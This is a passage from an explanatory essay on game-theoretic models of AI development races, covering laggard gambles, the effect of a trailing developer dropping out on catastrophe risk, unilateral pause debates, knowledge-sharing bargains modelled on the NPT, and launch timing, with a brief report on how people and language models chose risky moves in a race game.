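A leader may also slow down when a rival withdraws. In Gan's calculation, if one of three equally advanced labs commits to using only 0.06 percent of its computing power for capability research, the other two cut their share from 50 percent to 35 percent, because they have less to gain from a head start over a lab that has nearly stopped. A lab that expects slower rivals to be safer therefore has another reason to hold back.

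Rivals' reaction to a small cut is less predictable. In Gan's model, N labs compete for a prize worth Π, and each surviving lab has a business worth B. Rivals slow down a little if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. With two labs, N(N − 2) is zero, so the rival always slows down. For rivals to slow down with three labs, the prize has to be worth more than three times B, and with four, more than eight times. Gan's labs start level, so these results apply only loosely to a developer that is already behind.

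### When either state can gamble on an early version

In the calculations so far, a developer cannot win early with an inferior product. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that can. The danger comes from attempts to deploy, and an attempt by either state, even the one about to lose, can cause a disaster that harms both.

Each of the two states has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and each can see the other's level. In each period a state either waits or deploys a version of the technology no more advanced than its knowledge allows. At the end of each period, a state below level 3 moves up one level with probability α, at no cost.

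Below level 3, an attempt has three possible results:

- A disaster, with probability δ<sub>0</sub> if the state deploys the most advanced version it can, and a lower probability δ<sub>1</sub> if it deploys the version one level below.
- Nothing, with probability σ<sub>1</sub> for a level 1 version and a lower probability σ<sub>2</sub> for a level 2 version.
- Victory, with the remaining probability.

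If both states deploy at once, the outcome of the more advanced version is determined first, and a coin toss sets the order if the versions are equally advanced. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, so its attempts cannot fail or cause a disaster.

The winner gets 0, the loser −e, and both get −1 in a disaster. Adding 1 to each payoff gives the scale used above. If the race never ends, each state gets −q, which is better than losing and worse than winning.

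Suppose one state is at level 2 and the other, the laggard, is at level 1. Assume for simplicity that the laggard expects its rival to win safely unless it acts. One attempt then has a chance of 1 − σ<sub>1</sub> − δ<sub>0</sub> of gaining it e, and a chance of δ<sub>0</sub> of costing it a further 1 − e. The expected gain is

e(1 − σ<sub>1</sub>) − δ<sub>0</sub>.

The product e(1 − σ<sub>1</sub>) therefore measures the temptation to gamble. It is large when losing is painful and the inferior technology has a good chance of having some effect.

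If two states are tied at level 2 and both wait, each has an even chance of reaching level 3 first, so each expects −e/2. A state that deploys the level 1 version once while its rival waits gains e(1 − σ<sub>1</sub>)/2 − δ<sub>1</sub>, which is positive when e(1 − σ<sub>1</sub>) is above 2δ<sub>1</sub>.

Stafford and colleagues prove a result with the same ingredients for the full game. If δ<sub>1</sub> is low, δ<sub>0</sub> is intermediate, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough, there is a threshold τ such that

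| Value of e(1 − σ<sub>1</sub>) | Which race is more dangerous? |
|---|---|
| Up to 2δ<sub>1</sub> | Neither: both states wait until one reaches level 3 |
| Between 2δ<sub>1</sub> and τ | The tie |
| Above τ | The gap |

The threshold τ lies between 2δ<sub>1</sub> and 1 − σ<sub>2</sub> − δ<sub>0</sub> + δ<sub>1</sub>. When the game has several equilibria, the comparison uses the one with the lowest risk, so it describes the best case.

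In one of their illustrations, δ<sub>0</sub> is 11 percent, δ<sub>1</sub> is 1 percent and σ<sub>2</sub> is 75 percent, which puts τ between 0.02 and 0.15. Suppose 1 − σ<sub>1</sub> is 14 percent. An attempt by the laggard then has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 3 percent chance of winning. If e is 0.9, the attempt is still worthwhile by the simple calculation (0.126 against 0.110), because losing is almost as bad as a disaster. If the laggard caught up first, it could deploy a version with a 13 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of disaster.

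*Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that a laggard is most dangerous when it is hostile to the leader and not very far behind. A laggard waits if it has little hope of winning or can live with losing. Stafford and colleagues suggest that outsiders might make the world safer by helping a frustrated laggard catch up or by helping the leader pull further ahead. They caution against treating this as general advice and think reducing enmity may work better.

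Models differ on whether developers in a close race cut corners. In the model of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), close rivals are the ones that cut corners, but states choose a safety level only once. In Stafford's model, tied states can wait, and each has a fair chance of being the first to reach a version that is both safe and effective. This gives them a reason to be patient that the other model leaves out.

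Safety research can also bring a laggard back into the race. In another example, e is 0.3, and a level 1 version does nothing half the time. When deploying at the limit of one's knowledge carries a disaster risk between about 17 and 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits. Below 17 percent, both states always deploy the most advanced version they have. A small cut in that risk, such as from 18 to 16 percent, can therefore raise the total risk. The simple formula puts the laggard's limit at 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 percent, which is close given that it ignores the danger from the leader's own attempts and the laggard's chance of catching up.

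Knowledge is free in this model, but Stafford and colleagues note that if competing became expensive enough, a state might have another reason to be reckless, deploying early just to end the race. They expect this to be rare, because governments can seldom turn enough of their resources into research for the cost to become unbearable.

### Deploying early to stop a rival's gamble

A leader that expects its rival to gamble has a reason to take risks itself. In the illustration with e = 0.9, the laggard's attempt lowers the leader's expected payoff by 0.110 through the chance of disaster and by 0.027 through the chance of losing. The leader avoids both of these risks if it wins first, so it may deploy a version it would otherwise have kept testing. Stafford and colleagues compare this with a preventive attack.

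The same motive applies in the every-contestant condition, where a higher accident ratio for the leader favours staying, because a trailing developer that finishes first shuts down the leader's dangerous work. If the leader's accident rate were 6 percent a year instead of 1 percent, the threshold at e = 0.2 would rise from 0.292 to 0.5, which is enough for the trailing developer to stay.

This motive disappears when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. The laggard's gamble then lowers the leader's payoff by 0.027 instead of 0.137, and only the ordinary wish to win remains. Stafford and colleagues find that their other results still hold here. A frustrated laggard still gambles because it hates to lose, but the leader no longer has to protect itself from the laggard's accidents.

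### People in a race game

Two papers published in 2026 report what players did when they fell behind in a version of the race game from *To regulate or not*. A Safe choice moves a player forward by one step and an Unsafe choice by one and a half. An Unsafe choice also earns 1.4 more points in that round, whatever the opponent does. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players share them.

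The risk is private, and only a winner or a tied winner can suffer a setback. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A player who is certain to lose can therefore choose Unsafe in every remaining round and collect the extra points without risk. This gives trailing players a reason to be reckless even if they have given up on winning, but that reason would disappear if any player's recklessness could ruin everyone.

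*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the task. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The results supported neither of the preregistered hypotheses. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

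The results on falling behind come from exploratory analysis and are weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26 percent. This estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance when the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. When the player's own last choice was Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler model that assumes position has the same effect in every situation, that effect is not significant.

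The effect of falling behind is hard to estimate, partly because Unsafe choices put players ahead. People inclined to take risks therefore end up in the lead, which can hide a real tendency for those who fall behind to take more risks. Adjusting for the first-round choice, a rough measure of how inclined a player is to take risks, makes the estimated effect of falling behind stronger.

The opponent's behaviour had a much clearer effect. In the model without interactions, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. A trailing developer that behaved like these players would respond more to whether its rival was working safely than to the size of the gap.

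### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* uses language models as players. In two-player races, each of seven models produced 60 sequences of play. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 56 percent for people and 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

The experiment also includes races with three to five players, where the researchers compared leaders with last-place players for two small OpenAI models.

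| Share of Unsafe choices | Leading or tied for the lead | In between | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no persona | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| GPT-5-nano, told to be risk-seeking | 63% | 54% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no persona | 84% | 85% | 87% |

With no persona in its instructions, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind. Since Unsafe choices push a player toward the lead, the real effect may be larger than the table shows. With instructions to be risk-seeking, it took more risks when it was ahead, which the researchers attribute mainly to reckless players moving into the lead. Position made almost no difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

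The wording of the prompt mattered far more. Among the models tested with the full range of risk personas, switching from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. In a separate audit, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. A model that loses track of the race cannot respond sensibly to being behind. The researchers treat all their behavioural findings as exploratory.

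## What happens to total risk when a trailing developer drops out

A trailing developer weighs its own payoff when it decides whether to stay, but its choice also changes the probability of catastrophe for everyone else. The direct effect of its exit is to remove one source of danger while the other developers work as before. The indirect effect is that the others may take more care, slow down or speed up once a rival has gone. Either effect can be zero, depending on the model.

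### One source of danger fewer

The table gives the direct effect in the two-developer example, first with the trailing developer's original completion rate of 0.05 a year and then with 0.005.

| Source of danger | Trailing developer's completion rate | Risk if it stays | Risk if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's system only | 0.05 | 11.4% | 10.0% |
| Winner's system only | 0.005 | 10.2% | 10.0% |
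| Every developer's work | 0.05 | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Every developer's work | 0.005 | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Both | 0.05 | 18.4% | 12.9% |

In the winner-only model, the exit matters only in races that the trailing developer would have won. The leader wins those races instead, so the risk falls by

(the trailing developer's chance of winning) × (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>).

In the example, the trailing developer's exit lowers the risk by one seventh of 10 percentage points, or 1.4 points. At the lower completion rate, the trailing developer wins only one race in 61, and its exit lowers the risk by 0.2 points. Even if its system were certain to cause a catastrophe, its exit would lower the risk by only 1.5 points.

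When every developer's work is dangerous, total risk falls by 5.7 points if a slower trailing developer drops out and by 4.7 points if a faster one does. Both have accidents at the same rate, but the faster one might also finish, which would end the danger from everyone's work.

In all of these cases, the effect of a developer dropping out depends on its solo risk, which is the risk it would create if it worked alone. In the two-clock model, total risk is the average of the developers' solo risks, weighted by each developer's combined rate of finishing and having accidents (a + h). Removing a developer therefore lowers total risk only if its solo risk is higher than the combined risk of the developers who stay. With accident risk only, this means that its accident ratio, h/a, must exceed their combined accident rate divided by their combined completion rate. The leader's solo risk is then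 0.01/0.31, or 3.2 percent, and the trailing developer's is 0.02/0.07, or 29 percent.

When a careful developer drops out, the race can therefore become more dangerous. Suppose the leader has an accident rate of 0.06 a year and the trailing developer has a rate of 0.001. The total risk is 14.8 percent if both stay and 16.7 percent if the trailing developer leaves, because the trailing developer would sometimes have finished first and stopped the leader's dangerous work.

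Whether a developer's exit raises or lowers total risk can depend on which period people care about. With the leader's original accident rate of 0.01, the careful developer's exit raises the risk over the whole race from 3.0 to 3.2 percent but lowers the risk in the first year from 0.92 to 0.86 percent. The exit reduces accidents at first but also prolongs the race, which leaves more time for accidents to happen.

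In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the more advanced firm creates danger, so the exit of a firm that is strictly behind has no direct effect on total risk. Any change in total risk depends on how the leader responds.

### How the others respond

When all capabilities are public in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the second team's exit affects risk only indirectly, by changing the top team's safety level. The second team never wins in this equilibrium, so its exit has no direct effect. The top team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. With three teams at capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, and an enmity of 1, the top team's safety level is 0.2. If the second team drops out, it rises to 0.7.

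| Who leaves | Gap between the top two that remain | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.2 | 80% |
| The third team | 0.2 | 80% |
| The second team | 0.7 | 30% |
| The top team | 0.5 | 50% |
| The second and third teams | No rival | 0% |

The second team's exit removes 50 percentage points of risk because the top team can then take more precautions. The third team's exit changes nothing while the second team remains, but once the second team has gone, it removes the remaining 30 points. A policy that persuades only weak teams to leave could look useless until it persuades the second team to leave too.

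Even the top team's exit lowers the risk here, because the new leader is further ahead of its nearest rival. This depends on the spacing between the teams' capabilities: if the third team's were 0.7, the top team's exit would leave a gap of only 0.1 and raise the risk to 90 percent.

These results also require everyone to know about the exit and the remaining teams' capabilities. If no team knows any team's capability, only the number of teams matters. With μ = 1 and e = 1, any team's exit then lowers the risk from 67 to 50 percent, even if that team had no chance of winning. A secret exit would not lower the risk, because the others would compete as if the team were still in the race.

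Gan calculates the effect of restraint in a race where every lab's work is dangerous. In the baseline race, three labs each have a research share of 50 percent, and the risk is 75 percent. One lab then commits to a lower share, and the other two choose their best responses.

| Restrained lab's research share | Other labs' share after responding | Risk if one lab is restrained | Risk if a rule binds all three | Share of the rule's benefit from one lab |
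|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Gan's figures also allow a rough split between the two effects. If the other labs had stayed at 50 percent in the first row, total cumulative hazard would have been about 0.94, and the risk 61 percent. The restrained lab's reduction in danger therefore accounts for about 14 of the 18 percentage points, and the other labs' slowdown for about 4. In the lower rows, the other labs' response accounts for only about one point, whereas in Armstrong's model it accounts for the whole benefit.

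If the lab closed altogether, the result would be different and would depend on how the hazard is divided. Gan's baseline divides the hazard by the number of labs, so closing one removes no danger at a given speed, but the other two slow down enough to bring the risk to 53 percent. If each lab instead carries a fixed third of the original hazard, the closure alone lowers the risk to 60 percent, and the other two slow down less than in the baseline.

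Gan assumes that the restrained lab keeps its commitment, but doing so would be hard. If all three labs promised to go slowly, each would gain by speeding up again, because another month of delay would then reduce the hazard by far less than a racing lab would need to make the delay worthwhile. A lab would find it harder to go back on its commitment if it had disbanded its research team than if it had only promised to use fewer chips.

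### "If we stop, others will cause it anyway"

Developers who fear the technology they are building often defend their work by saying that stopping would achieve nothing. This is true only if the race continues without them, the remaining developers don't become more cautious, and those developers are dangerous enough to replace the risk that the departure removes.

A trailing developer's exit can reduce total risk even if the race goes on, as it often would. In the two-developer example, the leader always carries on, yet the exit can still remove more than half of the risk. The size of the reduction depends on how much of the danger from the developer who leaves is replaced by additional danger from those who stay.

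| Source of danger | Catastrophes the trailing developer causes if it stays | Additional catastrophes the leader causes if it leaves | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's system only | 2.9% of races | 1.4% | 50% |
| Every developer's work | 5.3% | 0.6% | 11% |
| Every developer's work, completion rate 0.005 | 6.0% | 0.2% | 4% |

If only the winner's deployment creates danger, another developer wins whenever the leaver would have, so the share of the leaver's risk that is replaced is p<sub>1</sub>/p<sub>2</sub>. When the two systems are equally dangerous, all of that risk is replaced. If every developer's work can cause an accident, the leader causes additional catastrophes only because the race lasts longer. Most of the risk from a slow, accident-prone developer is added to everyone else's, so very little of it is replaced when that developer drops out.

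The argument still holds in one important case where every developer's work creates danger. If all developers have the same accident ratio, the risk over the whole race doesn't depend on how many there are, so the remaining developers fully replace the danger removed when one leaves. A catastrophe would come later on average, which has some value, but it would be just as likely.

If only the winner's deployment creates danger, a pause by the laggard can reduce the risk much less than a pause by the frontrunner. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states each choose to race or pause, and a state that pauses can still win but is less likely to. Suppose that the states are hostile, that the frontrunner wins nine times in ten when both race, and that the outcome depends closely on capability (σ = 0.1 in the model). If only the laggard pauses, its chance of winning drops from 10 to about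 2.4 percent, and the risk falls from 15 to 14.6 percent. If only the frontrunner pauses, it still wins two thirds of the time, and the risk falls to 5 percent.

A one-sided pause is therefore much easier to justify for the frontrunner. In the model, which counts a safe defeat as zero, the frontrunner pauses alone if it considers a catastrophe at least about as bad as victory is good. The laggard pauses alone only if it considers a catastrophe about 17 times as bad as victory is good. This result would change if the loser's work were dangerous too. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a losing state might still try to build its own system, which would affect the risk and the states' choices.

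Whether other developers would respond is partly an empirical question. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. This is some evidence that rivals can move together, but an endorsement requires very little of a lab, and it doesn't show how much work a lab would give up if a competitor stopped.

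### Why the size of the catastrophe can drop out of the decision

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* turns the replacement argument into algebra. In its two-player race, a catastrophe costs each player D whether it leads, by deploying first, or follows. That loss cancels when a player compares the two, so leading is better if

V > I/[(1 − 2S)q],

provided that S is below one half. As before, V is the value of a safe system, S the follower's share of it, q the chance that deployment is safe and I the leader's investment. With S = 0.2, q = 0.9 and I = 1, a player prefers to lead whenever V is above 1.85, whether D is 20 or 2,000. Fear of catastrophe has no effect on the choice.

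The paper's comparison with nuclear deterrence shows why. When both sides can retaliate, a state that refrains from a first strike avoids the catastrophe and gets a payoff of zero. If the prize goes entirely to the winner (S = 0), the state strikes only if V is above [I + (1 − q)D]/q, which is 3.3 when D is 20 and 23 when D is 200. In the AI race the threshold is 1.1 for both values of D, because the rival can still cause the catastrophe by deploying when a developer refrains.

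The cancellation follows from three assumptions: someone is sure to deploy, the two players' systems are equally likely to fail, and a player's development work adds no danger of its own. Together they describe a winner-only race in which replacement is complete. According to the paper, D also cancels with more than two players, but this too requires that an extra player add no accidents.

Now suppose that the work needed to compete for the lead has a probability x of causing the catastrophe before either player deploys, and that a player can avoid this risk by settling for second place. In the earlier example, with V = 3 and D = 20, leading was worth −0.84 and following −1.46, so following becomes better once x exceeds about 3.1 percent. If D is 200, the threshold falls to about 0.34 percent. A worse catastrophe now gives a player more reason to step back, as most people would expect.

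The paper proposes two remedies for the race it models. The first is for a regulator to make the player that deploys an unsafe system pay a private penalty, which appears on only one side of the comparison and so cannot cancel out. The penalty would have to be 2D to produce the decision that is best for both players together. The paper concedes that nobody could post that much collateral against global ruin, though a smaller penalty would still raise the threshold. The second remedy is for the players to share the prize. In the example with D = 20, giving the follower 40 percent has the same effect as the full penalty. Sharing the prize would also reduce the reward for dangerous development work, whereas a penalty triggered by deployment would not apply to an accident in a laboratory that never deployed anything.

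### The safer developer's reason to stay

If one developer's system is safer than its rival's, the shared loss no longer cancels, and this can be a reason to stay in the race. When S = 0, leading is better than following if

q<sub>self</sub>V − I + D(q<sub>self</sub> − q<sub>rival</sub>) > 0.

*Strategic Preemption* calls the last term the saviour premium. Suppose a developer's system would be safe with probability 0.90 and its rival's with probability 0.85. At D = 20 the premium is 1, which covers the whole investment. The developer would be willing to deploy first even if the system had no commercial value, just to stop its rival from doing so. The premium grows with D, so the people who fear catastrophe most may have the strongest reason to race.

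The same term is negative for the less safe developer. If it knows it is less safe, it wants to lead only when V is above 2.35, compared with 1.18 against an equally unsafe rival. But both developers may believe they are the safer one. Each then thinks it is helping the public by moving faster, and the paper warns that the resulting race is more dangerous for everyone. It finds this kind of reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI.

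A trailing developer whose finished system is safer than the leader's can still raise total risk if its development work is hazardous. Suppose the trailing developer in the two-developer example has a deployment failure probability of 2 percent, against the leader's 10 percent, but its accident rate is still 0.02. The total risk from development and deployment is then 16.1 percent if it stays and 12.9 percent if it leaves. To lower the total by staying, it would also have to work more safely. With an accident rate of 0.002, the total would be 11.9 percent.

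In late 2026 these arguments became a public dispute about whether AI companies should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", or SURA. The writer Scott Alexander opposed the idea. According to *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), one alternative he wants to keep open is for the more careful companies to move as fast as they can, build a lead, and use it to work on safety before less careful companies catch up. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees that safety takes money and time that only a company with a lead has. If the leaders paused, Decker argues, trailing companies would catch up and companies would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored Decker's post, though Decker says it did not influence these views.

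The two-developer example supports the argument "we are safer, so we should stay" for the leader, which is the safer of the two. If the leader left, the risk would rise from 11.4 to 20 percent in the winner-only model and from 7.9 to 29 percent in the every-contestant model. But the same numbers are a reason for the trailing developer to leave. The companies in a race can't all be safer than their rivals, and a company that is behind and no more careful than the leader can't use this argument.

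*Contra Scott on SURA* objects that the plan is in practice the same as an openly nationalist race, since both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Mowshowitz also points out that Alexander still supports a global pause, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks.

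Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues for a conditional pause. A leading company would stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if the others did not follow. The company would not have to guess the indirect effect in advance, because it would see how its rivals responded and would lose only part of its lead if they ignored the pause. Irving admits that the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions, which companies rarely do.

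The same question applies to states. Dario Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that the United States should pause as soon as possible to buy time and show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei's objection is about who would replace the United States, and Lifland's answer depends on China responding to the pause. By Gan's numbers, a one-sided slowdown may lower risk a good deal even when rivals respond only a little, but those numbers describe three evenly matched companies and are a weak guide to two hostile states.

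### Leaving in exchange for knowledge

A trailing developer might agree to drop out if the leader offered something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which a trailing state stops pursuing a powerful technology and the leading state shares other discoveries with it. They compare this with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

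In each period of the model, each state chooses whether to do research, at a cost of 1. Research has some chance of producing a discovery and, separately, some chance of causing a failure that harms both states. A failure does not end the race, so it is milder than a catastrophe, but every researching state can cause one. Any new discovery by the more advanced state may be transformative AI, which ends the race. After that, the winner receives a benefit in every period and the loser incurs a cost.

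Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery that it has already tested, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts research, the bargain ends for good and the race resumes.

Stafford and Trager assume that knowledge the leader has already tested carries no further risk, so the bargain halves the expected number of failures. In one of their examples, each state that does research causes expected harm of 0.25 per period to itself and 0.25 to its rival. By leaving, the laggard saves 1.25 per period in research costs and harm from its own failures. The leader avoids the 0.25 in harm from the laggard's failures and no longer risks being overtaken. In return, it gives up its exclusive use of older discoveries, and its income from each one falls from 0.9 to 0.45 per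 period.

The size of the gap determines whether both sides accept. A laggard that is very close would rather try to win, and a leader that is very far ahead may see no reason to make an offer. In this example, they agree only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. The laggard refuses at a gap of one, and the leader refuses at three or more. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. If losing the race lowers the laggard's payoff by 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard would accept at any gap, but the leader no longer makes an offer. Higher stakes can make cooperation easier because they give the leader more reason to remove a rival.

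Under other conditions, a larger gap always helps. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stops without being paid. If failures are harmful enough, the leader will pay a laggard to stop even if it cannot win, because its research still endangers the leader. The leader would not have this reason to pay if only the winner's deployment created danger.

Paying the laggard cash to stay out of the race would be simpler than sharing knowledge with it, but a cash agreement can unravel. While the laggard does nothing, the gap grows until the laggard can no longer threaten to return, and the leader stops paying. The laggard expects this and would return shortly before that point. The leader expects that too and would stop paying earlier still, and so on back to the beginning. Sharing knowledge avoids this by keeping the gap constant, so the laggard can still threaten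 to return. The unraveling happens when discoveries come quickly but the transformative one is far off. In some other cases, cash works and sharing does not.

The bargain can hold even when cheating is possible. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret, and the leader finds out only if the laggard causes a failure. The laggard still complies if the transformative discovery is far away or failures are very likely or damaging. In another, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one at fixed intervals. This arrangement can collapse through bad luck, because a leader that has discovered nothing for a while may have nothing left to share.

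Gan finds that sharing can also slow a race without anybody leaving. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance the whole industry and increase its risks. The labs would then choose the same pace that a common rule would set. Gan notes that actual publication falls short of this because labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

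The history of the NPT gives the bargain some support. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a draft that mainly prohibited the spread of nuclear weapons. States without them objected, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade, and the 1968 text added guarantees of access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances also helped keep that number low, and that some historians do not think the treaty was such a bargain. They also cite evidence that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although joining the treaty made a weapons program less likely. An AI version of the bargain would face the same problem if the shared discoveries helped the laggard return to the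 race.

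## Whether a shorter race is a safer one

When a developer drops out of a race, the race usually lasts longer. If every developer's work is dangerous, the others then have more time in which to cause an accident. People who want slower AI development expect that extra time would make it safer. Which effect is larger depends on where the danger comes from and what developers do with the time.

### When only the finished system is dangerous

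In a winner-only model, the length of the race does not itself affect the risk. The average wait for a finished system in the two-developer example is 2.9 years. If both developers doubled their completion rates, the wait would fall to 1.4 years, but each would be as likely to win as before and the risk would still be 11.4 percent.

Extra time matters only if it lowers p, the probability that the finished system fails. Suppose p falls by a tenth of its value each year for both developers. The risk is then 8.8 percent at the original speed and 9.9 percent at double the speed.

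*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms whose systems become better and safer the longer they work on them. The first to release gets more of the market, so both release too early. Qi then adds a compulsory wait between announcing a system and releasing it, during which the firm cannot improve it, and concludes that firms would announce earlier and release worse systems. That does not seem to follow from the model's payoffs. A wait that applies to both firms reduces their profits by the same factor no matter when they announce, so it gives them no reason to change the date. The public would get the same system later, and it would be no safer. A minimum quality standard works better in the model because it forces firms to spend longer on development.

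### How long to wait before a launch

Waiting also means that more people die of disease and old age before there is an AI that could prevent most such deaths. Bostrom (2026) counts these deaths in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In its basic model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years after a successful launch. The corresponding yearly death rates are m<sub>0</sub> = 2.5 percent before the launch and m<sub>1</sub> = 0.07 percent after it.

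Suppose the launch risk p falls at a rate g. Waiting a little longer has three effects per unit of time, where L = 1/m<sub>1</sub> is the life expectancy after a success:

- People gain one unit of ordinary life.
- The launch becomes safer, which is worth gpL.
- Some people die before the launch, which costs m<sub>0</sub>(1 − p)L.

The best moment to launch is when the gains no longer exceed the cost. Setting them equal and dividing by L gives

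p = (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/(g + m<sub>0</sub>).

This formula reproduces the waiting times that Bostrom reports.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch when the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

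When safety research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile. When it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

These thresholds are high because Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, so a catastrophe takes only the rest of their own lives. Anyone who also cares about future generations would want a much lower risk before launching. Other assumptions also change the results. If people discount the future at 3 percent a year, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years, but if they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, it disappears.

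### When every developer's work is dangerous

In an every-contestant model, each month of work carries a risk of an accident. Working faster reduces the number of months but may make each one more dangerous.

Suppose all developers multiply their effort by x. Their completion rates rise in proportion to x, and their accident rates rise as x to the power b. In the two-clock model, the odds of catastrophe (its probability divided by the probability of a safe finish) are Σh/Σa. They therefore change by a factor of

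x<sup>b</sup>/x = x<sup>b−1</sup>.

The table starts from odds of 0.1, a risk of 9.1 percent, and doubles everyone's effort.

| Exponent, b | Odds after doubling | Risk after doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 6.6% |
| 1 | 0.100 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0.200 | 16.7% |

A faster race is safer if the exponent b is below 1 and more dangerous if b is above 1. The exponent is low when much of the danger exists no matter how hard people work. For example, a stored virus can leak even on a day when little work is done. The exponent is high when hurried people skip checks or change several things at once.

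If only one developer speeds up, the result also depends on which one it is. In the two-developer example with b = 1, the risk is 7.9 percent. If the leader doubles its effort, the risk falls to 5.8 percent, because the leader is the safer developer and now finishes first more often. If the trailing developer doubles its effort, the risk rises to 11.1 percent. The leader's extra effort would raise the risk only if b were above about 1.84.

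### When the finishing date is fixed

This test assumes that working harder ends the race sooner. But some races end on a date the developers cannot change, such as the day a ban takes effect.

Suppose two developers each have an accident rate of 2 percent a year and the race lasts five years. The cumulative hazard is 2 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.20, and the risk of an accident is 18.1 percent. With one developer, the cumulative hazard is 0.10 and the risk is 9.5 percent. Adding the second developer nearly doubles the risk because, unlike in the two-clock model, it does not shorten the race.

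Extra effort now raises the risk whenever b is above zero. At b = 0.5, doubling both developers' effort raises the risk from 18.1 to 24.6 percent. With the same exponent, a faster race was safer when the date could move. Ending the race a year earlier without changing effort lowers the risk to 14.8 percent. A shorter race is therefore clearly safer when developers stop early, but not necessarily when they hurry to finish early.

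### Danger from time and danger from progress

The distinction between state hazard (danger from time) and step hazard (danger from progress) explains some of the possible values of b. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* credits this distinction to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

In the effort test, the danger per month from pure state hazard is the same at any speed (b = 0), so doubling the effort lowers the risk from 9.1 to 4.8 percent. With pure step hazard (b = 1), speed makes no difference. If the two kinds start out equal, doubling the effort lowers the risk to 7.0 percent. Neither kind gives developers a reason to slow down unless they learn something in the extra time.

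*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) examines a similar question for technology in general. It starts from a common argument that people who care about the distant future should want progress to slow down because it has made human extinction more likely. According to Gan, a 2026 version of the paper shows that faster development can lower the total risk if stopping is not safe. A civilization that stops at a dangerous level of technology faces that danger every year, but it may reach a safer level if it keeps going.

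Their conclusion carries over to AI only if the end of the race is safer than the middle. This holds by assumption in both the two-clock model and Gan's model, where accidents stop once the developers have finished. If advanced AI stayed dangerous, finishing sooner would mean living with that danger for longer. Speed could also be harmful if step hazard rose more than in proportion to the pace (b above 1). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner for this possibility.

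### Adding safety research

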